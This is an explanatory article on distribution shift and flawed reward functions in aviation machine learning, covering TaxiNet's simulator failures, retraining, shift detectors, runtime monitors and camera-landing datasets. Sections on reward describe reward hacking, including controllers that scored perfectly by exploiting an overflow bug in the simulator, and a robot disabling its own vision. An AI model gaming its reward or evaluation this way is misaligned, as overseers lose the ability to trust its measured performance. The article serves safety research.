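# Distribution shift and flawed reward functions as causes of AI failure in aviation and other safety-critical operations

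## Two ways a trained system fails: unfamiliar data and a flawed reward

Machine learning is a way of making software by training it instead of having engineers write the rule that turns inputs into outputs. Engineers choose a flexible mathematical function, usually a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples or by trial and error. Companies and hospitals now use such functions in safety-critical systems, whose malfunction can injure or kill. Some failures of these systems have familiar causes, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. Two other kinds of failure can happen even when every part works as built. In distribution shift, the system meets conditions that differ from those in its training data. In what researchers call reward hacking, training raises the system's score, but the score does not match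 what the designers wanted.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early paper that listed both failures. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision, and one that learned to clean on a factory floor might ruin an office with harsh chemicals. The paper distinguishes a wrong objective, which does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", from distribution shift, where the objective is right but the data are at fault. This matters in practice because a developer who mistakes a flawed reward for a shortage of data will collect more data and get the same behaviour.

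### How engineers show that an aircraft system is safe

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, describes the conventional approach to safety engineering. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, devise safeguards, write the safeguards down as requirements, build to those requirements and test whether the product meets them. For example, thrust reversers redirect an engine's exhaust forwards to slow an aircraft after touchdown. Deploying them in flight is a hazard, so one requirement is that they stay locked until the wheels carry weight. A few lines of code implement this by reading a switch on the landing gear, and an auditor can trace the hazard to the requirement, the code and the tests, and back again.

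Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), catastrophic failure conditions must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how that number is derived. The goal for all system failures together is less than one accident in ten million flight hours. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

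Engineers calculate such a rate from the structure of the system. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers then check the software by inspection and traced tests. Showing the rate with 95% confidence from testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years of non-stop flight by 10,000 aircraft. The method has a good record. By the National Academies committee's figures, a person who took one jet flight a day at the 2022 accident rate would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

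A learned function does not fit this process. Its only specification is its training examples, and no set of examples covers every possible input. An auditor cannot trace a requirement such as "detect the other aircraft" to the code, because no particular group of numbers in the network corresponds to it. No one can write that requirement in a form that a proof could use. The National Academies committee points out that engineers do not know how to specify formally that an image contains a car, and that proofs about networks do not yet scale to the large ones used for vision. Testing is the remaining option, but it cannot show that failures are as rare as one in a billion.

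The error rates are also far apart. The National Academies committee counts 5% errors as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compared with failure rates below one in a billion per hour for critical subsystems. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the ImageNet figure is per image and most misread images harm no one. Still, the committee judges the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone", and using the same units seems unlikely to change that. Duplicating a network also helps less than duplicating a pump, because two copies of the same network make the same mistake on the same picture.

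### When the data change

The mathematics of learning assumes that operational data come from the same source as training data. Write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the correct answer, such as "runway" or "no runway". P(x, y) is then the probability of meeting that pair. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as an inequality between the two settings:

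P_training(x, y) ≠ P_operation(x, y)

The joint probability of input x and answer y can be factored as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability of answer y given input x, or as P(y) · P(x | y). The kind of shift depends on which factor changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three kinds.

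In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each output given an input, P(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a network learns to find runways from pictures taken on summer flights and is then used in winter. Snow and low sun alter the pictures but don't change the right answer for any given picture.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, an airport camera that distinguishes drones from birds might be trained on equal numbers of each and be right 95% of the time on both. In training, 95% of its drone alarms are correct. At the airport, only one flying object in a hundred is a drone. Out of 10,000 objects, the camera flags 95 of the 100 drones and 495 of the 9,900 birds, so about 16% of its alarms are correct, even though birds and drones look the same as they did in training. Hodge and colleagues also count the appearance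 of an entirely new class as label shift.

Concept shift changes P(y | x), so the same input now has a different correct answer. In January 2005 the United States halved the vertical spacing it required between most aircraft at high altitude, from 2,000 feet to 1,000. A program trained on earlier radar records to flag aircraft too close together would have kept flagging pairs that were now legal.

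Covariate shift can come from an ordinary change in conditions. For example, a vision model might be right 99% of the time in clear air but 60% of the time in haze.

| Condition | Accuracy | Share of training data | Share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 98% | 80% |
| Haze | 60% | 2% | 20% |
| Average accuracy | | 98.2% | 91.2% |

Average accuracy is 0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 60% = 98.2% in training and 0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × 60% = 91.2% in operation. The error rate rises roughly fivefold, from 1.8% of images to 8.8%, although the model is unchanged. In a week of unbroken haze it would be 40%. More generally, Dietterich (2025) explains in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that statistical guarantees cover only inputs from the training distribution, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if operations concentrate where training data are sparse.

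Training that minimises average error tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, because improving on 2% of the data lowers the average only a little. The National Academies committee names this as one of three causes of distribution shift. The other two are training in a simulator that differs from the real world and training on data that leave out part of the operational design domain (ODD), the declared set of conditions in which a system is meant to work.

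The engineers could have foreseen the problem if they knew the operational mix. Amodei and colleagues describe the standard correction, which multiplies each example by the ratio of its operational to its training probability. Here each haze image is weighted by 10 (20% over 2%) and each clear image by about 0.82, and the reweighted average is 91.2%. But in a test set of 1,000 images, the haze figure would be based on only 20, and if the set contained no haze images, there would be nothing to reweight. The method also assumes that P(y | x) has not changed, which the engineers can check only with correct answers for operational data.

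The National Academies committee prefers to replace the average with a separate accuracy target for each scenario in the operational design domain (ODD). Under that approach, the 60% result would have failed on the first day of testing. This seems clearly right for haze, but it helps less with conditions that nobody thought to list. The committee acknowledges this limit. It expects systems in open environments to keep encountering new conditions, so it wants developers to continually detect them, collect data and retrain.

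Detecting unfamiliar data is the hard part of that loop, because a model facing it does not necessarily produce low-confidence outputs. Amodei and colleagues found that speech recognisers they had trained on clean recordings assigned high confidence to their mistakes on noisy ones. A runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the learned component can be trusted, may have the same weakness if it is also learned. Networks tend to represent only the features that their training task required, so they can process an object that is new in some other respect as if it were familiar. Staying inside the ODD, on which aviation regulators' proposals rely heavily, does not remove the problem. The haze in the example could fall well within the declared conditions, which is why Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the ODD from inputs inside it that the data or the model cover badly.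 The committee concluded in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

### When the score is wrong

The examples so far concern functions that label an input. Controllers often come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program takes an action, usually in a simulator, and receives a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the program so that actions which led to higher totals become more likely. The product is a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. The formula that issues the numbers is the reward function. (Engineers who prefer to minimise use a cost function, the same thing with the sign reversed.)

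Most real tasks have more than one goal, so designers usually write a reward that is a weighted sum of several terms. Consider a hypothetical controller for landing an aircraft. It loses 1 point for each second of flight, 5 points for each jolt that passengers would notice and 1,000 points for running off the runway. These weights determine how much risk the controller will trade for speed or comfort. A policy that maximises the total will accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving the runway whenever that saves more than a second, because the expected penalty is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 point. To avoid one jolt, it will accept an extra chance of nearly one in 200. No airline would agree to either trade-off, and quite possibly no engineer ever considered them; someone may have picked 1,000 because it looked large. Researchers have calculated similar trade-offs from published rewards for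 self-driving cars.

A much larger penalty changes the rate at which the system trades safety for time but doesn't remove the trade-off, and it can create a new problem. Suppose the runway penalty is ten million points and each simulated flight ends after 20 minutes. A policy that circles until time runs out loses 1,200 points. If its chance of leaving the runway when it lands is more than about one in 8,000, it now scores better on average by never landing.

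Robert Feldt, a Swedish software engineer, ran into both the problem of weights and a worse one in the 1990s. He wanted programs to control an arresting system, in which an incoming aircraft hooks a cable and a computer sets the brake pressure on two drums of tape attached to the cable. He used genetic programming, in which a computer generates a population of programs at random, scores each one in a simulator, and makes the next generation by recombining and mutating the high scorers. The scoring formula does the same job as a reward function, although genetic programming is not reinforcement learning.

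*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a score that added up penalties for stopping too late (the tape ran out at 335 metres), pulling the cable with more than 360 kilonewtons, slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity, and overloading the aircraft's structure at the hook. A program took an extra penalty if the aircraft was still moving at 335 metres, so that near misses scored better than programs that had barely braked. An addition like this, which is meant to guide learning and is not a goal in itself, is called a shaping term.

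Feldt capped the penalty for excessive deceleration at 1,000 in half of the runs and at 2,000 in the other half, to give that limit priority. In the published failure counts, programs evolved under the lower cap broke at least one limit in about 1,100 of 10,000 test landings on average, compared with about 1,500 under the higher cap. Individual programs ranged from 392 to 3,609 failures, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but doubling the maximum penalty for one safety limit clearly did not improve overall safety.

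The more serious problem was in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) retells the story in a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures. (It puts the aircraft on a carrier, while Feldt's paper has a runway.) Feldt expected the task to need many generations, but the system produced near-perfect controllers almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no error in the breeding algorithm, so he checked the simulated physics. When a program applied an enormous braking force, the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no strain on the cable, hook, aircraft or pilot, and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have torn a real aircraft apart.

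The limits in Feldt's score were sensible, but the measurement behind them failed. Lehman and colleagues class the case as a bug that evolution exposed, separately from their cases of badly chosen goals. The distinction is fair, though either kind of fault could harm the pilot. Amodei and colleagues treat both as reward hacking. Their discussion opens with an imagined program that finds a memory overflow in its reward function, some two decades after Feldt encountered a very similar error.

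Their suggested defences include combining several rewards, which they argue are harder to game than one. Feldt's score combined four penalties, but three were for excessive force, so a single false zero could satisfy all three. Feldt's wider project had the same problem. It bred programs in different ways so that, if they failed on different landings, a vote among them would mask the errors. Yet on 22 of the 10,000 test landings, 79 of the 80 programs failed together. Feldt called the evaluation environment a "single point of failure" and warned that it must be free of errors, since every program depends on it.

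### Where the two failures meet

Every simulator is inaccurate somewhere, and ordinary testing may never exercise the inaccurate parts. Optimisation, however, steers the search towards any error that raises the score. Each of Feldt's runs scored 1,000 programs in each of 200 generations, or 200,000 in all. A flaw that one random program in 10,000 would trigger should turn up about 20 times in a run of that size, and each program that scores higher because of it leaves more offspring. A simulator can therefore be accurate for most behaviour and badly wrong for the behaviour that training selects. When the trained policy moves to the real world, the fault in the reward calculation becomes a distribution shift, because training and operational data differ most exactly where the policy has learned to operate.

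Patching a flawed reward does not always fix it. Lehman and colleagues describe a case in which physicists supplied an energy model so that a colleague could evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists patched the model, but the next search violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In other cases in the collection, one or two patches were enough. The editors chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence that such failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

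A controller's outputs affect its later inputs, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. When a program steering an aircraft makes a small error, the aircraft moves off its path, the camera's view becomes less like the training images, and the next error may be larger. Training data from skilled pilots contain few examples of how to recover, because those pilots seldom stray far. Hodge and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning an unfamiliar situation may involve a whole sequence of observations and actions. They distinguish changes in sensor data, such as those caused by nightfall, from changes in how the world responds, such as a slippery surface under the tyres. A wet runway may look familiar on camera even though the brakes no longer work as they did in training. A network can therefore do well on recorded data but perform badly in a closed loop, where each output affects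 the next input.

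## Boeing's runway-taxiing network

TaxiNet is an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military's research agency, DARPA. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the programme looked for ways to keep checking that vehicles with learned components are safe, during both design and operation. Several universities and companies tried their methods on the taxiing task and have published an unusual amount of evidence about how the system fails, nearly all of it from a flight simulator.

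The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering command. In the version that Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, describe, the command depends on the sum

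−0.74 × (estimated distance in metres) − 0.44 × (estimated angle in degrees)

The minus signs turn the aircraft back towards the line, and when the sum is zero it goes straight. A constant error in the estimates therefore becomes a constant error in position. If the network always estimates that the aircraft is 2 m further right than it is, the aircraft will settle 2 m to the left of the line. If the angle estimate is always wrong by 3 degrees, the aircraft will settle about 1.8 m off. Either error would break Boeing's main requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

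### Searching for failures in a simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet by falsification, which means searching for conditions that make a system break a stated requirement. The method is related to the adaptive stress testing that engineers used on the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Boeing gave the testers at Berkeley a trained network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. After drawing their first conclusions, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The published numbers come from the copy, which behaved much like the original.

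Each 30-second test ran in a closed loop, with the X-Plane flight simulator drawing the camera images and calculating the aircraft's motion. The testers varied the cloud type, the rain, the time of day (6 am to 6 pm), and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft could start anywhere in a 2,000 m stretch of runway, up to 8 m from the centreline and at up to 30 degrees to it. An aircraft that starts 8 m away has already broken the 1.5 m rule, so the testers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end, which was possible from every starting point.

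In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this relaxed requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. These rates depend on the mix of tests and do not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport, where few taxi runs begin 8 m off centre and pointing 30 degrees the wrong way. But the testers regarded all these conditions as part of the system's normal operating range, so the failures happened inside the ODD.

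The testers then plotted performance against each quantity. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed to follow the line in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway. The airport map shows another runway crossing at around 1,450 m, and the crossing hides the centreline and edge markings.

The afternoon results were harder to explain. On clear days TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 pm, although the images were bright and sharp and it had done very well at noon, when the light was brightest. Dark cloud made performance worse at 8 am but better at 2 pm. The testers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under cloud. To check whether the shadow was the cause, they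 fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with X-Plane's shadows on and once with them off. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off. This experiment required a simulator, because removing the shadow on a real airfield also changes the light.

He, Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*. They tested a centreline tracker that also used a wing camera and X-Plane, with a network trained on images from 9 am. Its success rate stayed high until about 1 pm, then dropped sharply as the wing's shadow fell on the runway. They also pasted a small black square onto the images to imitate dirt on the lens. The square did little harm in most places, but it could greatly reduce performance near the horizon or the front wheel.

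To find out which part of TaxiNet was at fault, Fremont and colleagues replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle from the simulator and reran the failed cases. The aircraft met the relaxed requirement every time, so all the failures came from errors in perception.

The controller still affects how much harm those errors do. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) calculates how worst-case perception errors affect a taxiing controller at different settings. If the controller reacts too strongly to the estimated distance, it overcorrects and drives the aircraft off the runway. If it reacts too strongly to the estimated angle, the aircraft can drift away while appearing to be lined up. A more moderate setting keeps the aircraft on the runway despite the same errors.

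### Retraining on the failures

Fremont and colleagues next tried to repair the network by retraining it on new images drawn from the same range of conditions as the tests. They kept the number of images and the training settings unchanged. One version used random samples, and another used a Halton sequence, which spreads samples more evenly than random choice. A third took extra images from around the runway crossing and from the start of the runway, where the Halton version was still weak.

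| Network | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained, random samples | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained, evenly spread samples | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained, extra images of weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Training on new images removed the network's dependence on time of day and cloud, as expected if covariate shift caused the original failures. Sampling evenly also seems to have prevented most of the runway departures that remained after random sampling. However, the researchers report only one network of each kind, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

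The crossing remained difficult, so in the third version half of the training images came from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 m, up from a fifth. The aircraft then rarely left the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the line. The share of images from 400–1,200 m and 1,600–2,000 m fell from 60% to 15%, and this network did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. The overall score rose only because the gain at the crossing outweighed the loss elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might avoid the trade-off.

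They also tried adding images instead of replacing them, and found that collecting failures and training on them helped less than collecting more ordinary data. They trained the network with 82% success further, using its original images plus 20% more. Success rose to 85% when the extra images came from the ordinary mix of conditions, stayed at 82% when they came from an automatic search for failures, and fell to 73% when they all showed the crossing.

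This is probably because the crossing is a different kind of problem from the shadow. TaxiNet processes one image at a time, and where the markings are hidden, a single image may not contain enough information to locate the aircraft to within 1.5 m. More pictures of the same crossing would not add that information. A system that tracked the aircraft's recent motion might do better.

The researchers call the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intends to deploy. Even the 86% success rate is favourable, because the test runs used the same simulated runway and range of conditions as the new training images. It does not show how the network would perform at another airport.

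More recent measurements show how much lighting affects accuracy. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), part of a project for the Federal Aviation Administration, studies a hypothetical system for lining up an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. It uses small networks that other researchers had trained on public X-Plane taxiing images. The table gives the networks' average squared error, summed over distance and angle.

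| Training images | Tested in the morning | Tested under overcast | Tested at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast only | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions, including afternoon | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all conditions is by far the safest choice, and at night it outperforms even the network trained only on night images. But under overcast skies, its error is more than twice that of the network trained only on overcast images, even though it was trained on four times as many images.

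The hypothetical system has three cameras, each with its own network. One camera can break without disabling the others, but nightfall affects all three at once. Paul and colleagues therefore list out-of-distribution input as a separate failure condition and place a filter in front of each network to reject abnormal images. Much of the safety argument then depends on how well these filters work.

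### Detecting a change in conditions

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector for gradual changes such as nightfall. After each taxi run, the detector takes one new image and one image held back from the original data, and a small network predicts which is more recent. If conditions have not changed, the prediction has a 50% chance of being correct, however good the network is. A long streak of correct predictions is therefore evidence of a shift.

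The detector keeps a score, M, which starts at 1. After n guesses, of which S were correct, the score is

M = e^S / (0.5 + 0.5e)^n

where e is about 2.718. Each correct guess multiplies the score by about 1.46, and each wrong guess multiplies it by about 0.54. The two factors average exactly 1, so without a shift the score has no tendency to grow. Doob's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that it ever reaches 100 to at most 1 in 100. Luo and colleagues raise an alert at 100, which guarantees a false-alarm probability of no more than 1%. The fastest possible alert takes 13 correct guesses in a row.

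The detector was tested on 1,000 simulated taxi runs between 8 am and 10 pm. Runs before 5 pm served as the original data, and the detector then received the evening runs in order. Over 100 trials, it raised an alert after 14.45 runs on average, close to the minimum of 13, at a mean time of 5:12 pm. A version of TaxiNet trained only on morning images consistently failed from about 6:20 pm, 68 minutes after the mean alert time. An older statistical method raised its alert after 161 runs on average, at 7:25 pm, and missed the shift entirely in 34 of the 100 trials. In 300 trials without a shift, the new detector raised two false alarms.

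The 68-minute warning depends on heavy traffic. The simulation had 361 runs in five evening hours, or about one every 50 seconds. If there were only one run every 10 minutes, even 13 correct guesses in a row would take until after 7 pm, when the aircraft would already be failing. To give any warning before 6:20 pm, the detector needs a run at least about every six minutes, though these runs could come from several aircraft.

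The 1% guarantee also covers only false alarms, not how quickly a real shift is detected, and harmless shifts can trigger the detector too. Luo and colleagues intend the detector for decisions about later runs, such as whether to suspend operations or retrain, not for intervening during a run, so it could not have helped an aircraft approaching the crossing at 1,450 m. That would require a monitor that evaluates individual images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds for camera-based landing.

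### Slowing or stopping the aircraft

The avionics company Collins Aerospace used Boeing's taxiing platform to demonstrate runtime assurance, in which simpler, verified components take over when a monitor detects danger. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the neural network. The preferred one adds up velocity readings from GPS. Another finds the painted line with conventional edge detection. If neither is available, an inertial monitor starts from the last good position and adds up measured accelerations. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps determine when the system can resume normal taxiing.

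A selector chooses the position estimate with the highest confidence. Another component commands the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, slow down or halt, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft doesn't stop on the runway unnecessarily. Collins generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

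The team tested the design by deliberately using a badly trained network, which had learned only from morning images, and running it at 4 pm. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They did the same for a network trained on afternoon images and tested at noon. Cofer presents these as demonstrations and gives no failure rate.

Although GPS can overrule the network, Cofer argues that the aircraft needs the network for accuracy and performance, while the monitors provide safety. A monitor can be cruder than the network because it only has to detect that the aircraft is getting too far from the line. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing they probably can, since the aircraft's position can be measured in other ways and stopping is usually safe, but an aircraft in the air cannot stop.

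Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, used 500 simulated runs to train a monitor to predict when TaxiNet would stray too far. The monitor was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised most of its alerts on clear afternoons, which matches the shadow diagnosis. But the aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long patch of black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree could not predict this because none of its inputs described skid marks. A second monitor, given that information, switched control to a stand-in for a human pilot, which steered the aircraft back to the centre.

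Fremont and colleagues originally included a tyre mark in their search but dropped it when its effect proved negligible. One added mark evidently has a different effect from a long stretch of rubber. This kind of search can find failures only among the variables and values that its designers include.

Gupta and colleagues trained their monitor on camera images labelled by whether they came from starting positions from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway. They calculated these positions for 12 combinations of airport, time and cloud. They chose this method because the size of the network's error predicted danger poorly. Some small errors built up until the aircraft left the runway, while some larger ones did no harm. Comparing five separately trained networks did not solve the problem either, because in some positions all five confidently gave the wrong answer.

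When this monitor flags an image, the aircraft slows slightly, and repeated flags bring it to a stop. In one test case, the share of starting states that led the aircraft off the runway fell from 28.23% to 16.86%, so about 60% of those failures remained. The monitor also missed failures on a runway with yellow lines, because its training data contained no yellow lines.

### From simulated to real runways

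The simulator results show that these networks can fail in ordinary conditions and, in the case of the shadow, why. Real aircraft cast shadows and real runways cross, so there is good reason to expect similar failures outside the simulator. The percentages might be better or worse with a real camera, because X-Plane only approximates dawn light, worn paint and tyre rubber. The successes probably transfer less well than the failures, because the retrained networks learned from X-Plane's pictures and would meet a new distribution shift at any real airport.

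Much of the work on this system in 2025 and 2026 has tried to replace sample runs with mathematical proof. This is difficult mainly because no one has a formula for the image a camera will record from each position. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a taxiing benchmark that instead uses a second network to generate a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the picture. Competing programs try to prove that the resulting steering command stays close to a simple linear formula. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned model of the surroundings to verify a small network related to TaxiNet in a closed loop. Such proofs can cover far more images than any test programme, but they do not apply to long skid marks or crossings if the generator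 never produces them.

There have been fewer physical tests. DARPA reports that researchers installed their assurance software on a small test-bed aircraft, where it detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. The software also stopped the aircraft when the camera image was noisy or blocked. DARPA does not say how many runs the researchers made, and it mentions no tests involving shadows or runway crossings. Its programme manager said important work remained before the technology could be deployed.

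In 2025 Boeing tested automatic taxiing with a single-engine Cessna at a NASA site in California. Engineers in a trailer sent digital instructions to the aircraft, and the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. Boeing (2025) attributes the steering to "sensors and advanced systems" and does not mention TaxiNet, so the trial does not show that the network's faults have been fixed. The company plans more laboratory and field tests, and possibly one on a commercial jetliner.

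## Landing an aircraft by camera

Airliners already land automatically at airports whose instrument landing systems send radio beams along the approach path. Many smaller runways lack that equipment, but a camera-based system would need no equipment on the ground. If a monitor rejects an image during the approach, the aircraft has to climb away and try again, because it cannot stop as it could when taxiing. Doing so uses fuel and requires some other means of navigation.

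Researchers usually divide the task into three stages. A neural network finds the runway in the camera image and draws a rectangle around it. A second network uses the image inside the rectangle to estimate the positions of the runway's four corners to a fraction of a pixel. A conventional program then calculates the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from those corners.

The program has the corners' surveyed coordinates, so for any pose it can calculate where each corner should appear in the image. It searches for the pose that minimises

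Σ (distance in pixels between the network's corner k and the calculated corner k)²

where the sum runs over the four corners. At long range the answer is very sensitive to small errors. In an image 1,024 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a runway 45 m wide and 6,000 m away spans about seven pixels. If the program used only the width, an error of one pixel would change the calculated distance by 800 to 1,100 m. The runway's length provides more information, but Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, estimate that errors above two pixels can still shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach path.

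### Writing the operating conditions in numbers

Landing Approach Runway Detection (LARD), a public collection of runway images, shows how engineers can write an ODD for this task. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) covers the part of the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold, where the landing surface begins. Seen from the threshold, the aircraft must be within 3 degrees of the runway's centreline. Its angle above the ground, measured from a point 305 m past the threshold, must be between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. The nose can point up to 15 degrees below the horizon or 5 degrees above it. The limits on heading and bank tighten as the aircraft gets closer.

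| Distance before the threshold | Heading relative to the runway (yaw) | Bank (roll) |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000–4,500 m | within 24° | within 30° |
| 4,500–2,500 m | within 24° | within 15° |
| 2,500–280 m | within 18.5° | within 10° |

These angles allow the aircraft to be up to 314 m to either side and 198 to 574 m high at the start, and up to 15 m to either side and 18 to 53 m high at the end.

The remaining conditions are less precise. The runway must have piano keys, the painted stripes that mark the threshold at major airports, and the weather must be "optimal". Bougacha and colleagues give no figures for visibility, cloud or the angle of the sun. The clear afternoons on which the aircraft's shadow caused TaxiNet to fail would presumably count as good weather.

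These limits leave out night, fog, rain and snow, as well as the last 280 m, including touchdown. They also leave out most small airfields. Bougacha and colleagues started from the world's 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 whose satellite pictures were too poor to use. Many of the remaining airports already have radio landing aids, so the data are thinnest for the airfields where a camera would be most useful. The image generator also draws positions evenly from the whole permitted range, whereas real approaches cluster around the centreline and a slope of about 3 degrees.

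Another group can reasonably set different limits. Dario and colleagues applied somewhat different limits to the first version of LARD and removed the images that fell outside them before training, which left only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64%. The description "trained for landing" therefore means little unless the developer also states the numerical limits.

A network can also detect runways somewhat outside the ODD. Bougacha and colleagues defined an outer band in which at least one quantity exceeds its limit but stays within twice that limit. A network trained only on runways inside the ODD still found 57% of the 8,178 test runways in the band. Adding examples from the band to the training data raised this to 95%. The second network scored 0.87 on the usual detection measure, compared with 0.97 for the first, mainly because that measure counts every runway found in the band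 as a false alarm. When the researchers stopped penalising those detections, the two networks scored almost the same. Training slightly beyond the declared limits therefore seems to protect against small deviations with little loss of detection performance.

### Training on one source of images and testing on another

LARD 2.0 contains about 110,000 images from five sources: two flight simulators (X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator), two services that drape satellite photographs over the terrain (ArcGIS and Bing Maps), and Google Earth, which adds three-dimensional buildings to satellite photographs. All five can render the same approach from the same pose, so researchers can change the appearance of the images while keeping the geometry fixed, which is a nearly pure test of covariate shift. Half the airports are for training and half for testing, so no test runway appears in the training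 data.

Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven networks with the same design and settings. Five each learned from a single image source, five from all sources but one, and one from all five. The network trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on every other source. This matters for the taxiing results, most of which came from X-Plane. Networks trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps worked reasonably well on each other's images but less well on those from Google Earth and Flight Simulator. Google Earth was the best single source, probably because its images combine photographs with three-dimensional shapes.

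The network trained on all five sources had the best average score. Leaving out one source lowered scores much less than training on one source alone, and the networks trained on four sources scored nearly as well as the full version, even on images from the missing source. Leaving out Google Earth images even slightly improved the network's score on Flight Simulator. Training on varied sources clearly makes a network less dependent on the look of any one simulator. However, all five sources are synthetic, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy a network would lose with a real camera.

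A change of airport also reduces accuracy. In a 2026 study, Valentin and colleagues trained a corner-finding network on four of the LARD 2.0 sources. Its average error was 1.6 pixels on the training images and 4.4 pixels on the test images. The median rose much less, from 1.3 to 1.9 pixels, so most of the increase came from a minority of bad cases, many with hidden or partly cropped runways. For a landing system, those cases matter more than the median. A network without earlier training on general photographs had almost the same error on the training images but averaged 7.4 pixels on the test images.

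### Flights over real runways

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company, tested a camera-based landing system in Florida in March 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes two flights in a Cessna 182 with eighteen approaches, including standard landings and tests of robustness. The project considered the system for both pilot assistance and full autonomy.

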